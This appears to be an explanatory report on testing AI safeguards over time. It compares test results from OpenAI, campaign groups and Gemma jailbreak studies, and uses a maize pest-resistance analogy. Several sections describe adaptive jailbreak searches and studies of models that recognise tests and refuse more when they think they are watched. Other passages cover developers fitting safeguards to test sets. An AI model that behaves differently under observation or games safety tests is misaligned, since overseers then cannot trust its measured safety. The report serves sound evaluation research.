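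OpenAI's own figures suggest that a model update was the cause. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. It compared the updated version with the one from 15 August, using another AI model to check whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in those involving unhealthy emotional dependence.

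The update also changed responses to other harmful requests. Scores rose in 12 of OpenAI's 13 categories, including from 72% to 80% for non-violent crime and from 80.5% to 89% for instructions on self-harm. They also rose in all four tests with known jailbreaks. Only the score for extremism fell, from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI published no sample sizes or margins of error for these scores, so the drop may be due to chance.

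These tests may also overstate the improvements, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of requests, but on different ones. If the tester keeps only the requests that the old version fails, the old version will score 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme, and it can't explain the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found, since they took their opening messages from SpiralBench.

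The change was therefore real, and it was an improvement. But OpenAI published its comparison on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update. Until then, a developer using the model name would have had to run a test to learn how much the model had changed.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that test results from the programming interface may not apply to the app. In October, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the interface, although OpenAI presented the two as the same model. The comparison over time used only the interface, so it does not show how much the app changed for ordinary users.

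### Checks by campaigners and journalists

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has published several tests of OpenAI's models with requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use.

| Published | System | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 638 of 1,200 (53%) |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 63 of 120 (53%) |
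| November 2026 | ChatGPT, accounts of 13-year-olds | 41% of 120 |

The August figures come from Education Week (2025), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate names the model on its own page, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports the October test, the only one of the three known to have used the same requests on two models.

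GPT-5 gave 11 more harmful responses than GPT-4o. A reader can't tell whether this is due to chance without knowing which requests got different results from the two models. The p-value would be below 0.05 only if GPT-5 responded safely to no more than seven of the requests that GPT-4o had failed. The models differed much more clearly in how often they encouraged the user to continue the risky conversation, which GPT-5 did 99% of the time and GPT-4o 9% of the time.

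MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports how the group explains its results. OpenAI had moved GPT-5 from refusing towards "safe completion", which means giving as much help as its rules allow, and the group argues that this is less effective at preventing harmful answers. The drop in outright refusals that Ford and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The group published its report on 14 October, eleven days after OpenAI's update. If the group ran its tests before the update, its figure for GPT-5 was already out of date when the report came out.

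The other rows don't form a trend. GPT-4o's figure differs by 10 points between August and October 2025, as much as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The number of responses differed, and the requests may have differed too.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the researchers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds in four countries for the November 2026 test. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even alongside a warning. The result of 41%, compared with 53% in 2025, might reflect better safeguards, stricter rules for young users or different requests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) also reports that the figure rose to 82% after the researchers tried to get past the safeguards on requests that hadn't produced harmful answers. The tests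 don't support the steep decline in safeguards that a comparison of this 82% with the 2025 figure would suggest.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising stronger protections. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, tested it with more than 4,000 requests sent before and after the launch. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some got worse. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

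Journalists have done similar checks on a smaller scale. In January 2026, after xAI had restricted how its chatbot Grok could edit photographs of people, Reuters reporters tested it in two rounds about two weeks apart. Grok still produced sexualised images in most attempts, though less often in the second round. Each round had only a few dozen attempts, so the drop may be due to chance. Both rounds also came after the first restrictions, so they can't measure the effect of those restrictions.

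### How often safeguards got worse

These tests include seven comparisons between releases. Three showed improvement (GPT-4 in 2023, Pixtral and Qwen), and four showed deterioration (GPT-3.5, Claude, and two comparisons of GPT-4o with GPT-5). The results for GPT-3.5 and for the campaign group's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 may be due to chance. But Ford and colleagues also found a rise of 8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, using different requests and raters, which makes a real decline more likely. Several of the seven results are mixed, because a model improved on one kind of request and got worse or stayed the same on another.

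Another five comparisons tested the same product or model name at two different times. The model behind "gpt-5-chat-latest" improved greatly, and so did OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT's default model, probably because of the same update. Grok may have improved slightly, ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, and the results for ChatGPT for Teens were mixed. None of the five clearly shows safeguards weakening without an announcement, the change that regular testing is most needed to detect.

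Small declines could have gone unnoticed. Kaplan points out that earlier studies of drift in deployed models do not state how small a change they could detect, but a rough figure can be calculated for some of them. With 120 requests and about half of the responses harmful, a comparison of two overall rates reliably detects only changes of at least about 18 percentage points. With the standard error that Ford and colleagues report between rounds, the odds of a more harmful rating would have to roughly double or halve for the change to be reliably detected.

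The best-supported claim of drift is about "gpt-5-chat-latest". The testers used the same model name, opening messages and scoring both times, a second model stayed stable, and the company confirmed an update. The tests by Ford and colleagues support claims about differences between releases, but would be more convincing if one panel had rated both rounds. The campaign group's figures from 2025 and 2026 can't support a claim of drift in either direction unless the group shows that it kept the requests, accounts and scoring the same.

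## Changes that a fixed set of requests misses

Repeated tests like those of "gpt-5-chat-latest" can show that a system now answers certain requests differently. Companies and regulators usually want to know whether its safeguards still protect people. A steady block rate on a fixed set is evidence that they do only if the requests resemble those people now send to get harmful help, the system responds to them as it would in ordinary use, and the developer has not fitted the safeguards to those particular requests. If any of these conditions is not met, the block rate can stay at 99% while protection declines.

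### Attackers change their requests

Attackers change requests that fail and share the versions that work, so the requests in circulation tend to be ones that current safeguards don't block. Resistance spreads among mosquitoes in a similar way, but a working request can spread within hours. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes attackers who only send requests from those who send many and adjust them to the system's responses. A fixed set can represent only the first group, because its requests never change.

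In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (June 2026, revised in November), Mitra measured how well attacks found on one version of a model work on others. The study covered four generations of Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable models. For each generation, an automated search started from 400 HarmBench requests, altered them over 200 rounds, and kept a varied collection of those that an AI judge scored highest. Mitra ran the search three times per model and then tested each collection on the other three generations.

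| Requests that produced harmful answers | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, unaltered | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks found on the same model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Attacks found on one model generation worked on another in only 1.4% to 7.9% of cases. If a tester had kept the attacks found on Gemma 3 as a fixed set, the set's success rate would have fallen from 33.7% on Gemma 3 to 2.4% on Gemma 4, a 14-fold improvement. But a new search against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time, so the improvement against an attacker who adapts was less than threefold.

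Repairs by Google can't explain all of the 14-fold drop. Attacks found on the later generations worked on Gemma 1 only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, and Google can't have repaired Gemma 1 against attacks that nobody had found yet. An attack selected because it works on one model will often fail on another, whether the other is newer or older.

Mitra does not claim statistical significance, because the smallest possible p-value with three searches per model is 0.10. But all three results for Gemma 3 were worse than every result for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. The AI judge was a small model, and a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels it rechecked.

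The first version of the study counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Many of those answers were harmless, so this overstated the success rate of newly found attacks by a factor of 2 to 3, and that of replayed attacks by a factor of 6 to 16. Attacks from other generations avoided a refusal from Gemma 3 about 45% of the time, but produced harmful answers only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A tester who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the old attacks still worked well.

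In Mitra's study, the unaltered HarmBench requests produced harmful answers about twice as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 2 (400 requests, p ≈ 0.002). This suggests that a static set would have detected the decline between the two models, although Mitra argues that it would have missed it. But the unaltered requests greatly understated how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

### Known failures and real use

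A set built from real failures may also poorly predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI reports results on "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, checked whether these results predicted changes in ChatGPT after three new releases. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of harmful answer in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them. The researchers also replayed ordinary conversations and had the new model write the next reply, which correctly predicted the direction in 12.

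Three of the six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No version failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the score never changed. In real use, harmful answers about extremism rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6.

Replaying conversations has limits too. It mainly shows how a model treats ordinary users. A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Outsiders also lack the company's records. When the researchers used a public collection of older conversations instead, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time.

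New requests don't always give different results from old ones. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated harmful requests from records of real incidents and compared the results with those of existing fixed tests. When the fixed tests measured refusal, the two methods rated the same model as safer in about five in every six pairs. This agreement disappeared when the researchers averaged in two tests that measure harmful language in models' output instead of refusal.

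The fixed tests understated some differences between models. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 8.3 percentage points below the smallest on the new requests but only 1.1 points below it on the fixed tests, where nearly every model scored close to the maximum. Deniz and colleagues chose the new requests partly for how well they separated models, so some of the wider gap comes from that selection.

### Models that recognise a test

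Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real conversations. Exam-like formats made many of the tests recognisable. The tests covered coding, mathematics and misbehaviour such as scheming, so the figures may not apply to sets of harmful requests.

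*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of transcripts, including some from a set of harmful requests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

That trend can raise the block rate in repeated tests even if protection in real use stays the same. Suppose a system blocks 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise. A version that recognises the test 20% of the time will block 91.8% of the test requests. A successor that recognises it 80% of the time will block 97.2%, although both versions block 90% of harmful requests in real use.

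Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they act differently when they do. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied behaviour by sending 55 harmful requests to the model Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and reading its reasoning. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it described a test of the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it described the user as testing the model's safety.

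Some of this gap may arise because certain requests prompt both talk of tests and refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore added sentences about testing to reasoning that had none. In their main comparison, the refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher with a sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse than with one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (One passage in the paper reverses this result, apparently by mistake.) The researchers picked the 55 requests that prompted the most talk of tests, so the effect on a typical set is probably smaller.

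Other experiments may overstate the effect of recognising a test, because suppressing that recognition can also weaken the safeguard itself. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of their answers to standard sets of harmful requests. When the researchers suppressed the internal components most closely linked to such mentions in one model, QwQ-32B, refusals fell. The loss of the mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall, while about half of the fall occurred because the same components also contribute directly to refusal.

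The wider evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies on both sides, including one in which mentions of testing had little effect on behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that awareness of a test changes compliance with harmful requests, but that the size and direction of the change vary between models. A block rate measured in a test could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

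Testers can't solve the problem by discarding answers that mention a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently under test-like conditions, then removed every mention of testing they could detect in the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

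A better approach is to make the requests harder to recognise as a test, for instance by placing them in real conversations. In work by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified replayed conversations as possible tests at most 2.6 times as often as real ones. It identified conventional tests as such at least 18 times as often as real conversations.

### Safeguards that single requests don't reach

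Even a perfectly disguised request tests only the safeguards that it reaches. A company may suspend accounts after several suspicious requests, but a tester who uses a new account for each request will never trigger that rule, so the company could switch it off without changing the block rate. If the tester instead sends the whole set from one account, the company may restrict the account partway through, and the block rate will then depend on the order of the requests. The tester should therefore test account rules separately, by sending a fixed sequence of requests from new accounts and recording when the company steps in.

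A set of English requests also won't reveal that a new filter works badly in Swahili. A tester who translates the set needs a separate baseline in each language, since a translated request may be easier or harder to block than the original.

Long conversations are harder to test. A user may get harmful help through messages that each look harmless, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that static tests can't capture harm that emerges through sustained exchanges. A simulated user, like the one in the "gpt-5-chat-latest" tests, won't send every version of the model the same messages. The tester can instead give each version the same stored conversation and have it write only the next reply. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the new version would have ended the conversation sooner.

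Agents, which are systems that can use tools such as email or a web browser, may cause harm through their actions rather than their text. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. A document that an agent reads may also contain harmful instructions, even if the user's request is innocent. Testing this requires simulated tools that behave the same way each time. Williams and colleagues built a simulator with access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results. Another model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, did no better than chance. When the simulator lacked that information, the model picked correctly 88% of the time.

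### Fitting the safeguards to the requests

A developer who knows the requests can raise the score without improving protection much. Suppose a safeguard fails to block 10 of the 100 requests in a set, and 10% of similar requests outside it. If the developer trains the model to refuse those ten, or adds them to a filter, the block rate on the set rises to 100%. The block rate on similar requests stays near 90% unless the change also fixes the weakness that let the ten through.

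This can happen without any intention to cheat. Public requests can end up in training data through copied web pages. A developer who tests several versions and releases the one with the best score is also fitting the system to the set, even if no version was trained on it. Knowing how tests work may be enough to raise a model's score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a study in which models trained on documents about the design of safety tests then scored as safer, without mentioning that they were being tested.

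A filter that does much worse on new requests than on old ones may have been fitted to the old ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filter models on public collections of prompts and on 145 newly written prompts. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and the smallest drop among the ten was 6.5 percentage points.

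Young suspects that some filters had been trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts were also written in a different style and may have been harder, and a larger share of the public prompts were harmless. A better test would include a filter released before the public prompts existed. If its accuracy fell just as far on the new prompts, training on the public ones could not be the reason.

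### Secrecy, rewording and renewal

Keeping the requests secret, as MLCommons does with half of AILuminate, makes it harder for companies to fit their safeguards to them. Reusing the same requests also keeps the results comparable over time. But the tester has to send the requests to the company's system, and the company, which has the most reason to fit its safeguards to them, may log them in the first round. An agreement that the company will not keep or train on the requests would help, though outsiders could not easily check compliance. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining the requests or repeating the test.

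A tester can get some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by splitting the set at random and publishing only one half. If the block rate later rises on the published half but not on the secret half, the developer has probably fitted the safeguards to the published requests.

Rewording the requests makes memorising them less useful. However, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes how small changes in wording can flip a model between answering and refusing without changing the meaning. A reworded request may therefore be easier or harder to block than the original, and the tester could mistake the difference for drift. The tester can avoid this by sending both wordings in the same round. If the system blocks the originals much more often, its safeguards may depend on familiar phrasing. The reworded set will still lack any ideas attackers have had since the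 tester wrote the original.

Replacing part of the set in each round does add new ideas. The tester might replace 200 of 1,000 requests each time, so that a request stays in use for five rounds on average. The 800 requests shared by two successive rounds show whether the system has changed, and the 200 new ones show how it handles more recent attacks. The tester should choose which requests to retire at random, because retiring those that leak would make the set easier and retiring those that never leak would make it harder.

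The new requests may still differ in difficulty from those they replace. Deniz and colleagues address a similar problem by sending candidate requests to a panel of models and using the results to adjust the difficulty of the next batch. A tester could keep the same panel for years and choose replacements that draw harmful answers from it about as often as the retired requests did. The match would only be approximate, because the panel is a substitute for the company's own system.

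### Linking an old set to a new one

If the tester sends an old set and its replacement to the same system on the same day, the results can link the two series. Suppose set A leaks on 2% of requests in January and set B on 4%. In February the tester sends only set B, and 6% leak. The estimated leak rate for set A in February is then

A(Feb) = A(Jan) × B(Feb) / B(Jan) = 2% × 6% / 4% = 3%.

This assumes that a change in the safeguards multiplies the leak rates of both sets by the same factor. The assumption is reasonable if the sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions. It would fail if, for example, set B had more requests about fraud and the company had changed only its fraud filter.

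Each link also adds uncertainty. Set B has 1,000 requests, and its leak rate rose by a factor of 1.5, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1.0 to 2.2 if we treat the two months as separate samples. After four links with similar numbers of leaks, the combined change could be off by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. Pairing each request's outcomes from the two months would usually narrow the interval.

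Linking can't correct a series that fitting has already distorted. Suppose the safeguards originally leaked on 4% of the requests in set A, and the developer halved that figure before January by training on the set, without improving protection against other requests. The link would carry the false improvement into every later estimate. To detect it, the tester would have to send set B to a version from before that training, as in the comparison of two versions with two sets.

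### What a pass means

A fixed set can still detect accidents, although it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Attackers look for requests that get through, and a developer may choose repairs that raise the score, but accidents happen regardless of which requests are in the set. If a company switches off a filter by mistake, requests in the set are likely to get through along with new ones.

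In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune a model are probably unaware that doing so can weaken its safeguards. Running a fixed set of requests before and after fine-tuning takes little effort and can reveal such a change. The researchers also found that safety scores varied a surprising amount with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so one good result doesn't show that the next fine-tuned version will be safe.

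A fixed set also helps separate changes in the system from changes in how people use it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Users may have asked for different things, or OpenAI may have changed the model's standing instructions. Sending the same requests every week would help distinguish between these explanations.

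The best requests for catching accidents are ones that the developer has not trained the model on, because a model may keep refusing requests it was trained on after it has started answering similar ones.

A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because outdated requests and fitting to the test requests both tend to raise the block rate, and recognition of the test often does too. If a system still fails and the controls show nothing wrong with the test, the system probably has a real fault.

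In the monthly test of 200 requests described earlier, with an alarm at five leaks, a pass means only that the system gave harmful help on at most four of those requests, on that date and with those accounts, languages and settings. If an accident had raised the leak rate on such requests to 5%, the test would have had about a 97% chance of catching it. A smaller increase, or one limited to subjects outside the set, could easily have gone unnoticed.

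## Who runs the test and what a failure triggers

A test protects people only if somebody runs it in time and acts on a bad result. Insect-resistant maize in the European Union shows how hard that can be. The company that sells the maize tests pests for resistance every year, and a regulator reviews the results. Several results have fallen short, but the company's plan did not say clearly what had to happen when they did.

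### The test on corn borers

MON 810 is a genetically modified maize that produces Cry1Ab, a bacterial protein that kills the caterpillars of two moths, the European and the Mediterranean corn borer. The EU authorised it in 1998. In 2024 farmers grew it on about 70,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain. It makes up about 60% of the maize in north-east Spain, so selection for resistance is strongest there. Farmers who plant more than 5 hectares must also plant a refuge of ordinary maize, where susceptible insects survive and can mate with resistant ones.

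Monsanto Europe, which belongs to Bayer, holds the authorisation and reports to the European Commission every year. The Commission then asks its scientific adviser, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), to assess the report. EFSA can recommend changes but can't order them.

Since 2016 the company has tested both species at a single diagnostic concentration, much as WHO does for mosquitoes. Collectors gather caterpillars from ordinary maize, usually close to MON 810 fields, and laboratories raise them to adults and let them mate. The laboratories then put the newly hatched offspring on artificial food coated with Cry1Ab. After seven days they count the larvae that have died or have not moulted (shed their skin to grow). The concentration should prevent more than 99% of susceptible larvae from moulting.

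### Results below 99%

The Mediterranean corn borer has repeatedly failed to reach that level. The table gives the share of larvae prevented from moulting in each of five seasons, corrected with Abbott's formula.

| Season | Average for north-eastern Spain | Reference population |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 2019 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 2021 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 2023 | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| 2024 | 95.4% | 99.0% |

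The test result for European corn borers fell below 99% for the first time in the 2020 season. Álvarez, Camargo and colleagues (2022) wrote for EFSA, in *Assessment of the 2020 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, that the company should have investigated further. The company had also left a reference population out of that test, so it could not directly check whether the protein and the handling were sound. It added one the next season.

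The company's reasons for discounting low results have changed over time. *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, which EFSA published in 2025, reports the company's argument that the 95.8% average for Mediterranean corn borers did not indicate resistance because it did not differ significantly from the result for the reference population (p = 0.06). But the comparison used only three field results, one for each sampling zone, so even a large difference might not have been significant. EFSA replied that a comparison with laboratory insects can't be used to dismiss a low field result.

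Messéan, Devos and colleagues (2026) report in *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* that a year later the difference from the reference population was significant. The company still saw no sign of resistance and pointed out that the results had shown no trend since 2016.

That argument is somewhat convincing for the region as a whole. Field results from 2018 to 2021 ranged from 94.1% to 98.7%, so an average of 95.4% is not a new low. The results from the province of Girona are more worrying. They were 95.7% in 2022, 93.1% in 2023 and 91.8% in 2024. In the 2024 test, about 76 of 1,009 larvae from Girona moulted, when about nine would be expected. The drop from 2023 to 2024 could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain three results so far below 99%.

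EFSA also doubts the reference populations behind these figures. The company has replaced its reference population of Mediterranean corn borers several times since 2018, because of infections and variation in the insects' susceptibility. The company did not say how much MON 810 farmers grew in the part of Portugal that one replacement came from, so those insects may already have been exposed to it.

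The diagnostic concentration for this species may have the same flaw, because it appears to come from tests on heavily exposed populations. If that made it too high, the results below 99% are more serious than they look. Since 2021, EFSA has asked the company to recalculate the concentration using less exposed insects.

The test also uses too few insects to reliably detect a resistance gene at a frequency of 3%, the level EFSA wants. In 2024 the published detection limit was 3.1% for the Mediterranean corn borer and 7.8% for the European corn borer, for which the laboratory had only 166 adults to breed from. Even these limits are optimistic, because each is the frequency at which a sample of that size would contain, on average, one insect with two copies of the gene. At that frequency, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none.

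### Damaged plants in Girona

In October 2021, staff at a research station in Girona found Mediterranean corn borers damaging about a quarter of the MON 810 plants in a field trial. This was the first report of a corn borer damaging MON 810 in Europe, and it did not come from the annual test. *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed.

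The company collected 212 larvae from the damaged plants. Nearly three-quarters died during transport or rearing, so the survivors may not have been typical. When the company tested the survivors' offspring, the diagnostic concentration prevented 97.9% from moulting. This was within the normal range for field populations, so the result alone would not have raised an alarm. But five of the offspring, all from the same breeding cage, survived for ten days on MON 810 leaves and moulted.

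The company first found no evidence of resistance. After EFSA asked for more information, the company acknowledged signs of resistance genes but maintained that the population as a whole was not resistant. Its plan called for action as soon as anyone suspected resistance, but did not define suspicion or list the possible actions. The company investigated the damage and added Girona to its annual tests, but neither step could slow the spread of resistance. EFSA suggested measures that might, such as larger refuges, other forms of pest control, or an end to sales of MON 810 in the area. EFSA's assessment appeared 26 months after the damage.

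The company also relies on farmers to report problems. None of the 788 complaints that seed companies received in 2021 were about a loss of protection against corn borers. This is only weak reassurance, because in the 2024 survey 86% of the farmers who reported heavy corn borer attacks could not tell the two species apart.

### What has changed since

EFSA's *Assessment of the 2022 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of resistance that affected crops, but could not exclude a decrease in susceptibility among Mediterranean corn borers. The 2026 assessment reached the same formal conclusion, although by then EFSA had two more years of low results and new evidence from Girona. Two larvae from one breeding cage had survived both the diagnostic concentration and ten days on MON 810 leaves. Offspring of their siblings also seemed less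 susceptible, but an infection prevented 63% of the unexposed larvae from moulting and then destroyed the colony. EFSA went further in its detailed discussion, saying that resistance may be evolving in Girona.

There is also evidence that MON 810 still works. In 2024 the laboratory fed its leaves to more than 17,000 larvae of field-collected Mediterranean corn borers. Only one moulted, and none completed its development. EFSA considers this only partly reassuring, because the larvae soon tunnel into the stalks, which contain less Cry1Ab than the leaves.

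The main change is a more sensitive test, the F2 screen. The laboratory breeds a separate family from each pair of wild insects, mates the offspring with one another, and tests the grandchildren. If one wild parent carried a single copy of a recessive resistance gene, about one grandchild in 16 in that family should have two copies and survive. A hundred pairs carry 400 copies of the gene, so if 1% of copies in the wild population are the resistant version, there is a 98% chance that at least one pair carries it. EFSA has recommended this method since 2018. The company agreed to use it for Mediterranean corn borers from 2025, starting in Girona, but EFSA is still asking for the same screen on European corn borers.

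The plan for responding to resistance still does not specify which measures the company would take, or when. Messéan and colleagues note that the company has often explained why a recommendation was not feasible instead of adopting it or proposing an alternative.

### From a failed mosquito test to a new insecticide

WHO gives health services clearer steps to follow. Once repeat tests have confirmed resistance and tests at higher concentrations have measured its strength, they look for the mechanism. One way is to expose some mosquitoes to piperonyl butoxide (PBO), the enzyme blocker used in some bed nets, before the insecticide. If the insecticide then kills nearly all of them, the enzymes that PBO blocks explain the resistance. If many still survive, another mechanism is probably involved, and genetic tests can detect known mutations in the insecticide's target.

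The mechanism of resistance helps determine the remedy. Nets with PBO can help when the enzymes that PBO blocks cause much of the resistance. If a mutation protects against both DDT and pyrethroids, a spraying programme can't replace one with the other and needs an insecticide that acts on a different target. WHO also advises programmes to rotate insecticides before resistance becomes severe.

WHO can't force a government to follow this path either. Alternatives to pyrethroids usually cost more, and some African programmes sprayed fewer houses after switching. But after a failed test, a health ministry at least knows what to investigate next and which products it could buy. Spanish farmers have no other insect-resistant maize to switch to, because MON 810 is the only one grown in the EU.

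### Rules for AI safeguards after release

Most formal testing of AI safeguards happens before a model is released. The rules for later tests are looser, and none of the main rules requires a company to repeat a fixed set of harmful requests at regular intervals.

The EU imposes the broadest legal duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce serious risks. These duties continue after release. Developers must also report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office. But the law defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or major damage to property, so a fall in the block rate alone would not count.

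The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to monitor models after release and to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, such as a date or a change in who can use the model. For their most capable models, they must update their risk report to the AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they must respond, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The code links a bad result to a response, which the maize company's plan did not do clearly. But each developer sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk, and a request set is only one of many kinds of evidence it could use.

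Of these documents, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse come closest to describing a routine like WHO's, but they are only advisory. They recommend that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent, describe them, gather evidence that they work, and plan how to reassess them after release. The plan should cover regular tests, events that call for an extra test (such as the discovery of a new kind of attack), and the response to new evidence.

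Developers' frameworks mostly set conditions for release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy also covered the period after release. It required the company to show that it would quickly find and fix ways around the safeguards of its most capable models. Companies can rewrite these promises, and OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

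California gives such promises some legal force. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law does not prescribe a particular safeguard test, and a failed test without actual harm would usually not be a reportable incident.

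Federal testing has relied largely on agreements with companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. The agreements did not specify how often the institute would test a released model. Federal policy has kept changing since then.

Such access can produce quick repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in its released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The flaws concerned attacks on users rather than harmful requests from them, but the case shows that an outside tester and a company can find and fix a flaw in days, while the same process for corn borers in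 Girona has taken years and is not finished.

### Company testers and outside testers

A company is the obvious choice to run frequent tests of its own safeguards and diagnose failures, because it can test them more often and in more detail than anyone else. It can do things that outsiders mostly cannot: switch off one layer at a time, rerun old versions, inspect its filters' scores and test an update before users receive it.

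It also has the strongest reasons to explain away a bad result, because restrictions drive away customers. The maize company openly reported its results, sample sizes and controls, and EFSA could not have criticised its conclusions otherwise. But the company repeatedly interpreted low results as harmless. Companies testing AI safeguards would face the same temptation, and most publish far less about their tests. Outsiders can't tell from a percentage in a release document which requests the company used or how it scored the answers.

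Outside testers may also choose unrepresentative requests, misjudge answers or test an unusual configuration. A government institute that depends on the company's goodwill for access may soften its criticism, and a campaign group may gain attention from alarming results. Outside testers therefore still need to publish their methods and let the company reply.

More access makes outside tests much more useful. In 2025, experts from the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them versions without some of the safeguards and let them see the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. They reported more than a dozen weaknesses. With only an ordinary account, they would probably have needed longer to find out which safeguard had failed. Some tests should still use ordinary accounts, because the versions given to testers may have different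 settings from the public product.

Whoever holds the requests must also keep them out of training. Signatories to the EU code agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. An outside body could therefore hold a secret set and run it a few times a year, while the company runs its own set every week. A growing gap between the two block rates would be a reason to investigate.

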